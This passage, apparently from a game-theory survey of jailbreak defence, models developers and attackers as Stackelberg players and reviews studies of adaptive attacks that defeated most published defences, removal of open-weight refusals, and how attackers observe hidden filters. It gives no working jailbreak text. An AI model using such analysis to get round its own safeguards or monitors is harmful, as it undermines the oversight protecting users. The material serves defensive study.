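The committed defender has to know what an attack is worth to the attacker. Suppose the loss is 4 and $k$ is 1, and the defender thinks $M$ is 1 when it is 2. It buys 1 unit of discovery, the attacker succeeds 29% of the time, and the total cost is 2.17. A defender that knew the true value would deter the attack for 2, so the mistake adds 0.17. If the defender instead thinks $M$ is 2 when it is 1, it buys 2 units when 1 would have been enough, which adds 1. Overestimating $M$ is therefore worse when the loss is 4. With a loss of 40, underestimating it would add 10.7, while overestimating it would still add only 1.

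The attacker's alternatives also affect this value. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail against one model can try another. If a different company's model would serve just as well and costs $58 to jailbreak, an attacker has little reason to spend $1,000 on a better-protected one. This makes deterrence easier for a single developer, but the attack may move to another company's model.

Investment deters only attackers who know about it. Suppose an attacker expects the simultaneous-move defender's rate of 0.64 and searches at 0.16, but the defender has secretly raised its rate to 1. The attacker still succeeds about 14% of the time, and the defender's total cost is 1.55, compared with 1.44 if it had stayed at 0.64. The attacker must also believe that the spending will continue, because a defender that has deterred everyone is tempted to cut its testing budget. A long contract with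 outside testers might make continued spending more credible.

The race also has only one vulnerability, so the attacker's opportunity ends when the defender finds it, whereas a model can have many jailbreaks. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, about one in 16. If the developer blocked half of them, an attacker would need about 32 tries on average instead of 16. Each repair would lengthen the search without ending it. To deter the attacker, the developer would then have to block enough jailbreaks that the expected effort of searching outweighed the value of success.

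Finally, much depends on when the attacker pays. Majumdar and Chavan assume that it pays for all its search in advance, which fits someone who spends weeks building tools. An attacker who buys queries one at a time can stop as soon as the defender fixes the vulnerability. If searching at rate $x$ costs $cx$ per unit of time and the race lasts $1/(x+m)$ on average, the attacker's expected payoff becomes

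$$(V - c)\,\frac{x}{x+m}$$

If $V > c$, this is positive for every $m$ and increases with $x$, so the attacker searches as hard as it can however much the defender invests in discovery. Discovery then lowers the chance of a compromise but cannot deter the attack, and the best defender is the same in both models.

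## What changes when the defender faces many kinds of sender?

The race to find a vulnerability had one kind of attacker and no other users. A deployed model also serves legitimate users, who may send the same prompts as an attacker. A request to explain how intruders exploit a known flaw in a web server could come from an administrator protecting a server or someone hoping to break into one. Prompts like this are dual-use, meaning the same answer serves legitimate and harmful purposes. Unless later messages reveal the sender's purpose, the defender has to treat both senders alike.

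### One policy for every type

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader does not know which type of follower it faces, only how often each type occurs. A type is a set of payoffs, and the follower knows its own type. The leader commits to a single policy, and each type plays its best response to it. In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) used such games to plan patrols against robbers who differed in which goods they valued and how much they had to lose if caught.

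Suppose the leader takes action $i$ with probability $x_i$, and type $\theta$ has frequency $\mu_\theta$. Let $R^\theta_{ij}$ and $C^\theta_{ij}$ be the payoffs to the leader and to that type when the follower takes action $j$. The leader's problem is

$$\max_x \sum_\theta \mu_\theta \sum_i x_i R^\theta_{i\,j_\theta(x)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad j_\theta(x) \in \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i C^\theta_{ij} \;\text{ for every } \theta$$

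This is the earlier bilevel problem with one inner problem for each type. Followers again break ties in the leader's favour.

### The same words from users and attackers

Suppose 60% of the people who might send a certain dual-use prompt are legitimate users, and the defender gains 10 from answering one of them. The other 40% are attackers, and the defender loses 25 from answering one. If the defender always answers, it gains an average of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ per potential sender from legitimate users, and loses $0.4 \times 25 = 10$ from attackers if they all send the prompt. An attacker gains 5 from an answer and loses 1 by trying. A refusal is worth 0 to everyone.

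If the defender answers with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the attackers try, the payoffs are

$$U_D = p\,(6 - 10s), \qquad U_A = 5p - 1 \;\text{ for each attacker who tries}$$

The simultaneous game has no equilibrium in which the defender always answers, since that would attract every attacker and make refusing better, or always refuses, since that would attract none and make answering better. In the only equilibrium, $p = 0.2$ leaves attackers indifferent, $s = 0.6$ leaves the defender indifferent, and the defender's payoff is 0.

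A defender who commits to $p = 0.2$ earns $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$, because attackers gain nothing by trying and stay away. If it answered any more often, they would all try and it would earn $-4p$. The simultaneous model leads to the same policy but a different result, because its defender can't keep attackers away. If fewer than 60% of them tried, the defender would gain by answering everyone. As with investment in finding vulnerabilities, deterrence works only if the defender cannot relax once attackers stay away. To avoid relying on indifferent attackers to stay away, the committed defender could answer 19% of the time. It would then earn 1.14, and an attacker who tried would lose 0.05 on average.

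The policies also differ at some levels of harm. The table varies the defender's loss if all attackers try and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Loss if all attackers try | Simultaneous defender | Committed defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always answers, earns 3 | Always answers, earns 3 |
| 5 | Always answers, earns 1 | Answers 20%, earns 1.2 |
| 10 | Answers 20%, earns 0 | Answers 20%, earns 1.2 |

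With a loss of 5, answering is worthwhile even when every attacker tries, so the simultaneous defender answers everyone. The committed defender does slightly better by refusing most legitimate users to deter the attackers. This is optimal for the defender, but it would look like severe over-refusal to anyone who tested the model with legitimate prompts.

These results all depend on the defender not knowing the sender's intent. A defender who could tell users from attackers would answer every user and refuse every attacker, for a payoff of 6 in either model.

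The calculation also assumes that each attempt subtracts 1 from the attacker's payoff. At $p = 0.2$, an attacker who keeps resending the prompt needs five attempts on average, so it loses 5 to gain 5. If resending subtracts nothing, the attacker loses only 1 in total and eventually gets an answer, so no positive answering probability deters it. The defender could instead make one random draw for each account and keep the result, but this only helps if new accounts are expensive.

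### Casual and expert attackers

Now divide the attackers equally into two types. Casual attackers gain 5 from an answer and together cause a loss of 2 if they all succeed. Experts gain 20 and together cause a loss of 8. Both still pay 1 to try, so casual attackers stay away when $p$ is at most 0.2, and experts only when it is at most 0.05. The committed defender's payoff is

$$U_D = \begin{cases} 6p & \text{if } p \le 0.05 \\ 6p - 8p = -2p & \text{if } 0.05 < p \le 0.2 \\ 6p - 10p = -4p & \text{if } p > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

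The defender's best commitment is now to answer 5% of the time, down from 20%, which earns it 0.3. Legitimate users get fewer answers because of experts, who make up a fifth of the potential senders. A defender who moves simultaneously also answers 5% of the time, but three quarters of the experts attempt a jailbreak and the defender earns 0.

Deterring everyone is not always best. If the experts caused a loss of 4 instead of 8, the defender would do better to answer 20% of the time, deterring only the casual attackers and tolerating the experts, for a payoff of $0.2 \times (6 - 4) = 0.4$. The choice depends on how common the experts are and how much harm each one does, so a defender who misjudges how common each type is may deter the wrong group.

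### Checking who is asking

The defender can also try to find out who is asking. Several AI companies introduced programmes for this in 2025 and 2026, often called "trusted access". The company checks a user's identity or employer and gives approved users answers that it withholds from others.

Suppose the users who pass the checks account for half of the legitimate value, and no attacker passes. The defender answers approved users every time and everyone else 5% of the time, so it earns

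$$3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 3.15$$

This is more than ten times what it earned without checks. The simultaneous defender would earn 3, so commitment now adds only 0.15, half as much as before. The order of play matters less as the defender learns more about intent.

The checks need not be perfect. If a tenth of the experts passed and always got answers, the defender's payoff would fall by 0.8 to 2.35. The defender would do better with the checks than without them unless more than about 36% of the experts passed. Checks can also deter attacks by making them more expensive. An expert with approved access gains 20 and loses 1 by making the attempt, so a false identity is not worth buying if it costs more than 19.

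Only people who can prove a professional need benefit. Anyone who cannot, such as a student or an independent researcher, still gets an answer one time in twenty.

Checking users and reviewing what they do with their access both take staff time. Kim and colleagues propose treating the allocation of reviewers as a security game, in which an auditing organisation divides human experts and weaker language models among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Mistakes in medicine may be rarer than mistakes in coding but far more harmful. The reviewers then test the model in their assigned fields, and the same method could guide monitoring after release. The paper reports no experiments, and it describes learning about attackers from limited data, such as jailbreak logs, as an unsolved problem.

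Even reviewing requests after answering them can let a defender answer more often. Suppose reviewers examine a random half of all requests for the dual-use prompt, recognise every attacker they examine, and close that attacker's account, which is worth 10 to the attacker. An attacker then gives up $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$ on average by trying. Casual attackers always stay away, and experts stay away if $p$ is at most 0.3. Without identity checks, the defender earns 1.8 before paying the reviewers, compared with 0.3 without review. The reviewers have to choose requests at random because attackers would avoid a predictable pattern.

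### How hard is the best commitment to find?

With one prompt, the defender only has to compare a few answering probabilities, one for each type's threshold and one for always answering. Finding the best policy is much harder when the defender must balance many actions against types with conflicting interests. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that this problem is NP-hard in general, but easy when there is only one type.

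Approximation does not help much in the worst case. If the leader faces $\tau$ types and its payoffs are never negative, it can pick a type at random and commit to the best policy against that type alone, which earns at least $1/\tau$ of the optimum on average. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala prove in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio unless P = NP, even if each follower has only two actions. Their proof treats each type as a point in a network and constructs the game so that the leader cannot get desirable behaviour from two connected types at once. A fast way to find the best commitment would then also find the largest set of points with no two connected, which is a well-known hard problem.

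Exact methods can still be practical for games of moderate size. An older approach merges all the types into one follower, whose every action is a complete list of what each type would do. With 14 types and four actions each, there are $4^{14}$ such lists, or about 268 million. DOBSS, the method of Paruchuri and colleagues, keeps the types separate and needs only $14 \times 4 = 56$ yes-or-no variables:

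1. For each type $\theta$ and action $j$, the variable $q^\theta_j$ is 1 if the type chooses that action and 0 otherwise. The method can ignore mixed responses, because if a mixture is a best response, so is every action in it.
2. A constraint makes each choice a best response. With $a^\theta$ as the type's best payoff and $K$ as a very large number, it is
$$0 \le a^\theta - \sum_i C^\theta_{ij}\,x_i \le (1 - q^\theta_j)\,K$$
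The left inequality means that no action pays more than $a^\theta$. The right one means that the chosen action pays exactly $a^\theta$, and it has no effect on the other actions.
3. The leader's payoff contains products $x_i q^\theta_j$. Replacing each product with a new variable, plus some constraints to keep the variables consistent, turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

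Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a security robot patrols two houses at a time and a robber chooses one house to rob. With four houses, DOBSS solved games with 14 types of robber within 400 seconds, while two methods that merge the types could handle only five types in half an hour. DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport program.

One of those slower methods searched for the best Nash equilibrium, so the tests also compared the two game models. The best equilibrium was as good for the patrol as the best commitment when there were two or three houses, but almost 8% worse on average when there were four.

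A language model's policy covers too many prompts to list in a payoff table, so a developer could not use DOBSS to choose individual replies. The method is better suited to coarser decisions, such as how to divide reviewers among subjects or how strict to be with each class of account.

### Learning about unknown senders

These calculations assume that the leader knows the types and their frequencies, which a developer rarely does. One response is to prepare for the worst mix of types. In the example with casual and expert attackers, answering 5% of the time earns the defender 0.3 however many of them are experts, because nobody attacks. If all the attackers are casual, that is 1.7 less than the defender could earn by always answering, since they would cause a loss of only 4 even if they all succeeded, leaving $6 - 4 = 2$.

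The defender can also learn from experience how common each type is. Letchford and colleagues describe a way to do this when the leader knows each type's payoffs but sees only what followers do. The leader compares two nearly identical policies to which only one type responds differently. In the dual-use example, experts stay away when the defender answers 4% of the time and try when it answers 6%, while casual attackers stay away in both cases. The increase in requests therefore measures the number of experts, as long as legitimate users don't also change their behaviour. But the defender must answer some experts to learn this, and Letchford and colleagues admit that the leader may lose too much while learning for the method to suit real security work.

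The problem becomes much harder if the payoffs are unknown as well. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who plays $T$ rounds, each against a follower drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. They measure regret, the total payoff the leader loses compared with always using the best commitment:

$$R_T = T \cdot \text{OPT} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big]$$

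Here OPT is the leader's average payoff per round from the best commitment, and $u_t$ is its payoff in round $t$. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down their payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, the worst case is on the order of $2^{64}$. The proof uses games in which the leader earns nothing unless its policy falls in one tiny region. Trying a policy outside that region gives no information about where it is, so the leader has to search one region after another.

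The dual-use example has no such hidden region, because the defender can raise $p$ gradually and watch for attacks. The difficulty also comes more from not knowing the payoffs than from not knowing the frequencies. When the leader knows the payoffs, *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives algorithms whose regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the leader sees only the followers' actions.

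Bollini and colleagues achieve the same $\sqrt{T}$ growth in regret with unknown payoffs if the leader learns each follower's type after the round. At this rate, the average regret per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold. Their algorithm estimates how common each type is and sets the rarest types aside. It then works out how the remaining types respond, discards policies that clearly perform too poorly, and repeats with half the margin of error.

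A developer sees the prompts people send but usually doesn't find out their types, meaning who they are or why they sent the prompts. Investigating a sample of accounts would reveal some types, so reviewers can help the developer choose its next policy as well as deter attacks.

The setting of a request is sometimes a clue to the sender's type. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026), which includes AI red-teaming among its motivating examples, models a leader who sees a context before committing to a policy. An adversary can keep the leader's average loss from shrinking if the link between context and type can be arbitrary, but the leader can learn the link if it belongs to a sufficiently simple class that the leader knows. The leader doesn't have to identify every type correctly, since confusing two types does no harm when the same policy suits both.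 For a jailbreak defender, the context might be an account's history or the product in which the model runs. But attackers can create accounts that look like a researcher's, and the link between context and type would then change as they adapted.

### Attackers who imitate other types

A learning defender gives attackers a reason to misrepresent themselves. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a follower can gain by responding as if it had different payoffs. The paper's example is abstract but could describe a developer and one large customer. The developer earns 1 if its strict filter is on and the customer stays, and 0 otherwise. The customer earns 1 from staying with the filter off, 0 from staying with it on, and 0.2 from moving to a rival.

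If the filter is on with probability $x$, staying is worth $1 - x$ to the customer. The rival's offer is worth 0.2, so the customer stays as long as $x$ is at most 0.8. A developer who knew this would commit to 0.8 and earn 0.8, and the customer would earn 0.2. But if the developer has to learn the customer's payoffs from its behaviour, the customer can act as if the rival's offer were worth 0.99 and leave whenever $x$ is above 0.01. The developer then settles on 0.01 and earns 0.01, while the customer earns 0.99. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always compute the false payoffs that benefit it most in polynomial time.

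Even if followers pretend permanently, they can't push the leader's payoff below what it can guarantee whatever they do. In the dual-use example, the defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everyone. It would earn less than 0 if it kept answering some prompts while all the experts attacked, so the experts can't maintain that outcome by deception.

Experts can gain by pretending to be casual attackers during testing and then attacking after release. Suppose they stay away while the developer tests a policy of answering 20% of the time. The developer sees no attacks and releases a model with that policy. The experts then start trying, and each attempt earns them $20 \times 0.2 - 1 = 3$ on average. The developer earns −0.4 instead of 0.3 until it changes the policy.

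Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, are more optimistic about learning from a follower who plans ahead. They prove that in games with randomly generated payoffs, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. Pricing, their starting point, is an exception. A seller who faces the same patient, strategic buyer in every round cannot do better than to repeat the best single-round price, because the buyer would refuse good offers now to get lower prices later.

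The dual-use example may be closer to pricing than to a random game, because the defender chooses a single number and the attackers differ only in the threshold at which they start trying. The result also requires the leader to commit to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, followers hide information for fear of worse terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect. A developer who tightens its filters whenever it notices misuse gives attackers the same reason to hold back during testing. Albert and colleagues also assume that the leader faces the same follower throughout, whereas an attacker can return under a new account with no record.

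## How much of the defender can an attacker observe?

The attacker knows the defender's whole policy in the Stackelberg model and has observed none of it in the simultaneous-move model. Most real attackers have observed part of it, and how much depends on how the provider offers the model. An attacker who loses an account keeps whatever it learned before the ban.

### From downloaded weights to hidden filters

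*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. At the second level, the attacker can only send prompts, but sees the probabilities the model gave to each token as well as the reply. At the third, it sees only the reply.

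The leader-follower game best fits models with downloadable weights. The attacker can test the model as often as their hardware allows, nobody sees the tests, and the developer cannot change the downloaded copy. However, the attacker can also alter the defender, which patrol games do not allow. According to the UK AI Security Institute, attackers can remove a downloaded model's trained refusals with few resources and switch off any separate monitoring model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure reflects the missing safeguards as well as the attacker's greater ability to observe the model, so it does not measure the value of observation alone.

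Token probabilities show an attacker how close a model came to answering. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000. An attacker who sees only text and sends the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of getting only refusals. An attacker who also sees token probabilities can learn from a single reply that the model might have begun differently. The leader-follower model fits this second case well, at least for the prompts the attacker tries.

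With text alone, each reply is one draw from the defender's policy. If the true answering rate is $p$, an estimate from $n$ attempts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attacker estimates a 20% rate from repeated attempts, the standard error is 4 percentage points after 100 attempts and 1 point after 1,600. An attacker can therefore learn the policy for one prompt with a modest number of attempts, but not for every possible prompt. One working jailbreak is enough, so the attacker doesn't need the full policy. The attacker is still a follower, but has to search for a good response and may miss the best one.

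Hidden filters make it harder and riskier for an attacker to observe the defender. The attacker may not know whether the model or a filter blocked a request, and it may lose an account each time a request is blocked. In the earlier example, the provider closed an account worth 2 after 60% of failures, so an attacker who failed 500 times would lose accounts worth 600 in pursuit of a jailbreak worth 10. Such an attacker has to rely mostly on what it expects the defender to do, as in the simultaneous model.

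Probing can also change the policy that the attacker faces. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to take in more context. An attacker whose probing gets an account classified as higher-risk might therefore end up studying a policy that doesn't apply to ordinary accounts.

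But once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can respond to the defender without having studied it themselves. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models for biological misuse. One took ten minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known method worked, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new method.

An attacker can prepare a jailbreak on one model and send it to another. If the models are unrelated, the attacker has observed nothing about its target, and a simultaneous-move game fits. If they share training data or one derives from the other, a weakness in the first is some evidence of a weakness in the second, so the attacker has a noisy observation of its target.

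### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Many papers test defences with fixed sets of prompts that worked on earlier models. Such prompts represent an attacker who has not seen the new defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

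The attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist prompt injections. A filter called PIGuard did better than most defences, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

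Observation does not explain the whole increase, because the adaptive attackers also had far more computing power. The aim was to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. More access also helps only an attacker who can exploit it. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. With current methods, an attacker who downloads the weights but does not alter the model may therefore gain less of an advantage than the extra information would suggest.

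Data Sentinel, one of the defeated defences, was a detector trained with a minimax objective to catch adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried. A minimax objective protects only against attacks that training can represent, and a real follower may find others.

Laboratories now use both kinds of test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card describes regression tests, which use jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new attacks by the company's latest automated red-teamers. The new attacks come closer to a Stackelberg follower than the regression tests do, as does Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK's AISI introduced in February 2026. OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red also benefits from querying its target.

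### Does a little noise destroy the value of commitment?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a first mover loses its whole advantage if the follower observes its choice with even slight noise. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game similar to Bagwell's. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

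| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. If it can see the leader's choice, the leader chooses S and earns 4.80. If the players move simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both choose C and the leader earns 3.20.

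Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong with a small probability $\epsilon$. If the follower were certain that the leader would choose S, it would dismiss any signal of C as an error and choose S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and earn 6.40. The Stackelberg outcome is therefore no longer a pure-strategy equilibrium, and the only one left is for both to choose C.

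Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. In Huck and Müller's game, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S with probability $1-\epsilon$. A signal of C is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously. It always chooses S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C it chooses S with probability

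$$\frac{1-4\epsilon}{2-4\epsilon}$$

The leader earns about 4.78 when 1% of signals are wrong and 4.60 when 10% are, so a little noise only slightly reduces its advantage. Another mixed equilibrium stays close to the simultaneous outcome, and the equations alone do not determine which one the players will reach. In the laboratory, 20 leaders played five rounds at each noise level. In the last round, 19 chose S when 1% of signals were wrong, and 14 did when 10% were. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the theory to several leaders and followers. For almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game still holds approximately when the noise is small.

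Bagwell's argument requires a leader who can deviate without the follower being sure of it. A developer who releases weights cannot do this, because the attacker has the model itself, but a provider with a hidden filter can. If attackers were certain that the filter was strict, they would attribute an occasional success to luck, and the provider could quietly loosen the filter to reduce over-refusal.

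Noise can also hide which action the leader randomly draws, and this kind of noise helps the defender. In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study a follower who knows the leader's probabilities and gets a noisy signal of the action drawn. They prove that the leader does no better than in the Nash equilibrium and no worse than if the follower saw the action perfectly. In the game where a defender blocks either role-play or ciphers at random, an attacker without a signal succeeds half the time. An attacker whose signal is right 75% of the time succeeds 75% of the time, and one with a perfect signal always succeeds.

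### When only some attackers are watching

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model for a defender who does not know whether the attacker can observe it:

1. Chance decides whether the attacker will be able to observe the defender's policy, which happens with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$.
2. The defender commits to a policy without learning the result.
3. An attacker who can observe the policy responds to it. One who cannot must act on what it expects the policy to be.

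Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that the attacker observes the defender's policy before attacking. The game is the Stackelberg model when $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 1 and the simultaneous-move model when it is 0. For values in between, the defender's best policy may not be optimal in either model. The game is hard to solve because the defender has infinitely many possible commitments, and Korzhyk and colleagues suggest approximating these with a finite list.

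The dual-use prompt is simple enough to solve by hand. In the version with a loss of 5, always answering earned $6 - 5 = 1$, and committing to answer 20% of the time earned 1.2. Suppose now that only a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the attackers can see the policy. If the others expect the defender to answer everyone, they will still try, and answering 20% of the time earns

$$0.2 \times \big(6 - 5(1 - p_{\text{obs}})\big) = 0.2 + p_{\text{obs}}$$

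This is more than 1 only if over 80% of the attackers observe the defender. Below that, the defender should answer everyone, as in the simultaneous model.

In the version with a loss of 10, the defender benefits from being observed. It answers 20% of the time in both models, but earns 1.2 if attackers observe its policy and 0 if they don't. Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of attackers who observe the policy, and $n$ the share of all attackers who can't observe it but try anyway. The defender earns $0.2(6 - 10n)$ by answering 20% of the time and $6 - 10p_{\text{obs}} - 10n$ by answering everyone. The 20% policy is an equilibrium only if answering everyone is no better, which requires $n$ to be at least $0.6 - 1.25p_{\text{obs}}$. The defender therefore earns at most $2.5p_{\text{obs}}$, up to a limit of 1.2, which it can reach once 48% of attackers observe the policy.

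Whether attackers observe the defender may depend on what observing costs them. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader eliminates the value of commitment. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to check, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that contests in which the follower can pay for a more precise signal also have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

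The problem may be milder for jailbreaks because an attack is also an observation. An attacker whose prompt is refused learns about the defense with no extra effort. But deterrence has to work before the attacker tries, so it depends on attackers checking the defense first or learning from others' failures.

Even attackers who observe the defender may draw the wrong conclusions from a small sample. Korzhyk and colleagues cite experiments by Pita and others in which people chose a target after limited observations of the defender. The defence that worked best was designed on the assumption that people have an anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to an initial guess. A jailbreak defender who wants to deter people with a strict policy may therefore need to make the policy obvious.

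### How long a commitment lasts

An attacker's knowledge of the defender is useful only until the defender changes. Suppose a provider updates its filters at random times, once a week on average, and every update blocks whatever jailbreak an attacker is working on. An attacker who needs seven hours will finish before the next update with probability $e^{-7/168}$, or about 96%. With daily updates the probability is about 75%. Real updates leave many jailbreaks working, so these figures probably understate the attacker's chances.

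Quick updates limit how long an attacker can use a jailbreak, but they also weaken the provider's position as leader. A provider who can loosen a filter silently needs another way to convince attackers that it will stay strict, perhaps its track record.

Parts of a defender can also change at different rates. Refusals trained into the weights may stay the same for months, while a filter can change overnight. Anthropic says the classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5 might change in response to feedback and experience. It can also adjust their "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests they block as a precaution.

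A provider can even withdraw a hosted model. Soon after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported a claimed jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic later removed access for all users to comply with a US government order to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic has since redeployed the model.

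Nobody can recall released weights. The developer's commitment is credible because it cannot loosen the safeguards in them later, but it also cannot repair those safeguards. The commitment covers only the weights as released, since anyone who downloads them can retrain them. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open protein models was effective but might not survive such retraining.

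A provider of a hosted model can commit to part of a policy and leave the rest open. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can promise only to stay within some set of actions. If the possible promises divide the leader's options into intervals, the leader's payoff lies between the simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. With other kinds of promise, it can fall below even the lowest simultaneous payoff.

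In the dual-use example with a loss of 10, a provider might promise never to answer more than 19% of the time. Attackers would then stay away at any rate within that limit, so the provider would choose 19% and earn 1.14, almost the full value of commitment. A promise never to exceed 50% would gain the provider nothing, because both sides would return to the simultaneous equilibrium, where its payoff is 0.

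Anthropic has published something similar to such a limit for Fable 5. It lists uses that the classifiers should always block, such as developing ransomware, and uses they should allow, such as installing security patches. Two dual-use categories fall in between, one mostly blocked and the other partly blocked. Attackers can use the list to predict what will be blocked, but Anthropic can revise it, so it binds the company less than releasing weights would.

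### Should a developer keep its defences secret?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues apply the same principle to language models by assuming that the attacker knows the defence's design. Under this assumption, the defender plans for a Stackelberg follower, who chooses an attack after observing the defence.

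In a zero-sum game where the defender can randomise freely, the minimax theorem implies that the defender loses nothing by assuming the attacker knows its strategy, as long as the result of each random draw stays hidden. Similarly, a cipher's design can be public as long as its key stays secret, and users can replace a stolen key.

Secrecy about the design can help a defender who falls short of this ideal. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection. It runs the model a second time with a different task, which the attacker is assumed not to know, and checks whether the model takes the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore stopped about one attack in five, but the attacker could still learn enough from trial and error to succeed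 most of the time.

Secrecy has this modest benefit, but it makes deterrence harder. In the dual-use example, deterrence required more than 80% of the attackers to know the policy. Secrecy also hinders people who look for flaws on the developer's behalf. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5 system card how its cybersecurity safeguards work, and it invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

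Keeping a discovered jailbreak secret gives the provider of a hosted model time to repair the flaw before others learn of it. With released weights, secrecy can only delay the jailbreak's spread, because the developer cannot repair the copies that people already have. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity includes "discoverability", meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score on this measure, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

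## How does each model change the training update?

A developer who trains an attacker and a defender together can choose which game the training solves. Each small training step moves a model's weights against the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest. In a simultaneous-move game, the developer calculates the defender's gradient as if the attacker's weights were fixed. In a Stackelberg game where the defender moves first, the calculation also includes how the attacker will change in response.

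### Four training procedures

Let $t$ be the defender's weights and $a$ the attacker's. Their losses are $L_D(t,a)$ and $L_A(t,a)$, and their learning rates, which set the size of each step, are $\eta$ and $\beta$. There are four common ways to arrange the updates:

1. Simultaneous steps: calculate both gradients at the current weights, then update both models together.
$$t \leftarrow t - \eta\,\nabla_t L_D(t,a), \qquad a \leftarrow a - \beta\,\nabla_a L_A(t,a)$$
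2. Alternating steps: update the attacker, then calculate the defender's gradient against the new attacker and update the defender.
3. Near-converged attacker: repeat the attacker's update until it barely improves, then update the defender once, treating the attacker as fixed.
4. Differentiating through the response: run $K$ attacker updates and keep track of how the result, $a_K(t)$, depends on the defender's weights. Then update the defender with the gradient of $L_D(t, a_K(t))$, which includes that dependence.

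Only differentiating through the response changes the formula for the defender's gradient. The other procedures differ in which attacker the defender trains against.

### The leader's gradient

If the attacker has fully converged, calculus gives the effect of its response directly. Let $a^*(t)$ be the attacker's best response. At that point a small change in $a$ no longer lowers the attacker's loss, so

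$$\nabla_a L_A(t, a^*(t)) = 0$$

This stays true as $t$ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $t$ is also zero:

$$\nabla^2_{at} L_A + \nabla^2_{aa} L_A\,\frac{da^*}{dt} = 0$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that $a^*(t)$ is smooth near this point if the matrix $\nabla^2_{aa} L_A$ has an inverse. Solving for $da^*/dt$ and applying the chain rule to $L_D(t, a^*(t))$ gives the leader's total gradient:

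$$\frac{dL_D}{dt} = \nabla_t L_D - \nabla_a L_D\,\big[\nabla^2_{aa} L_A\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{at} L_A$$

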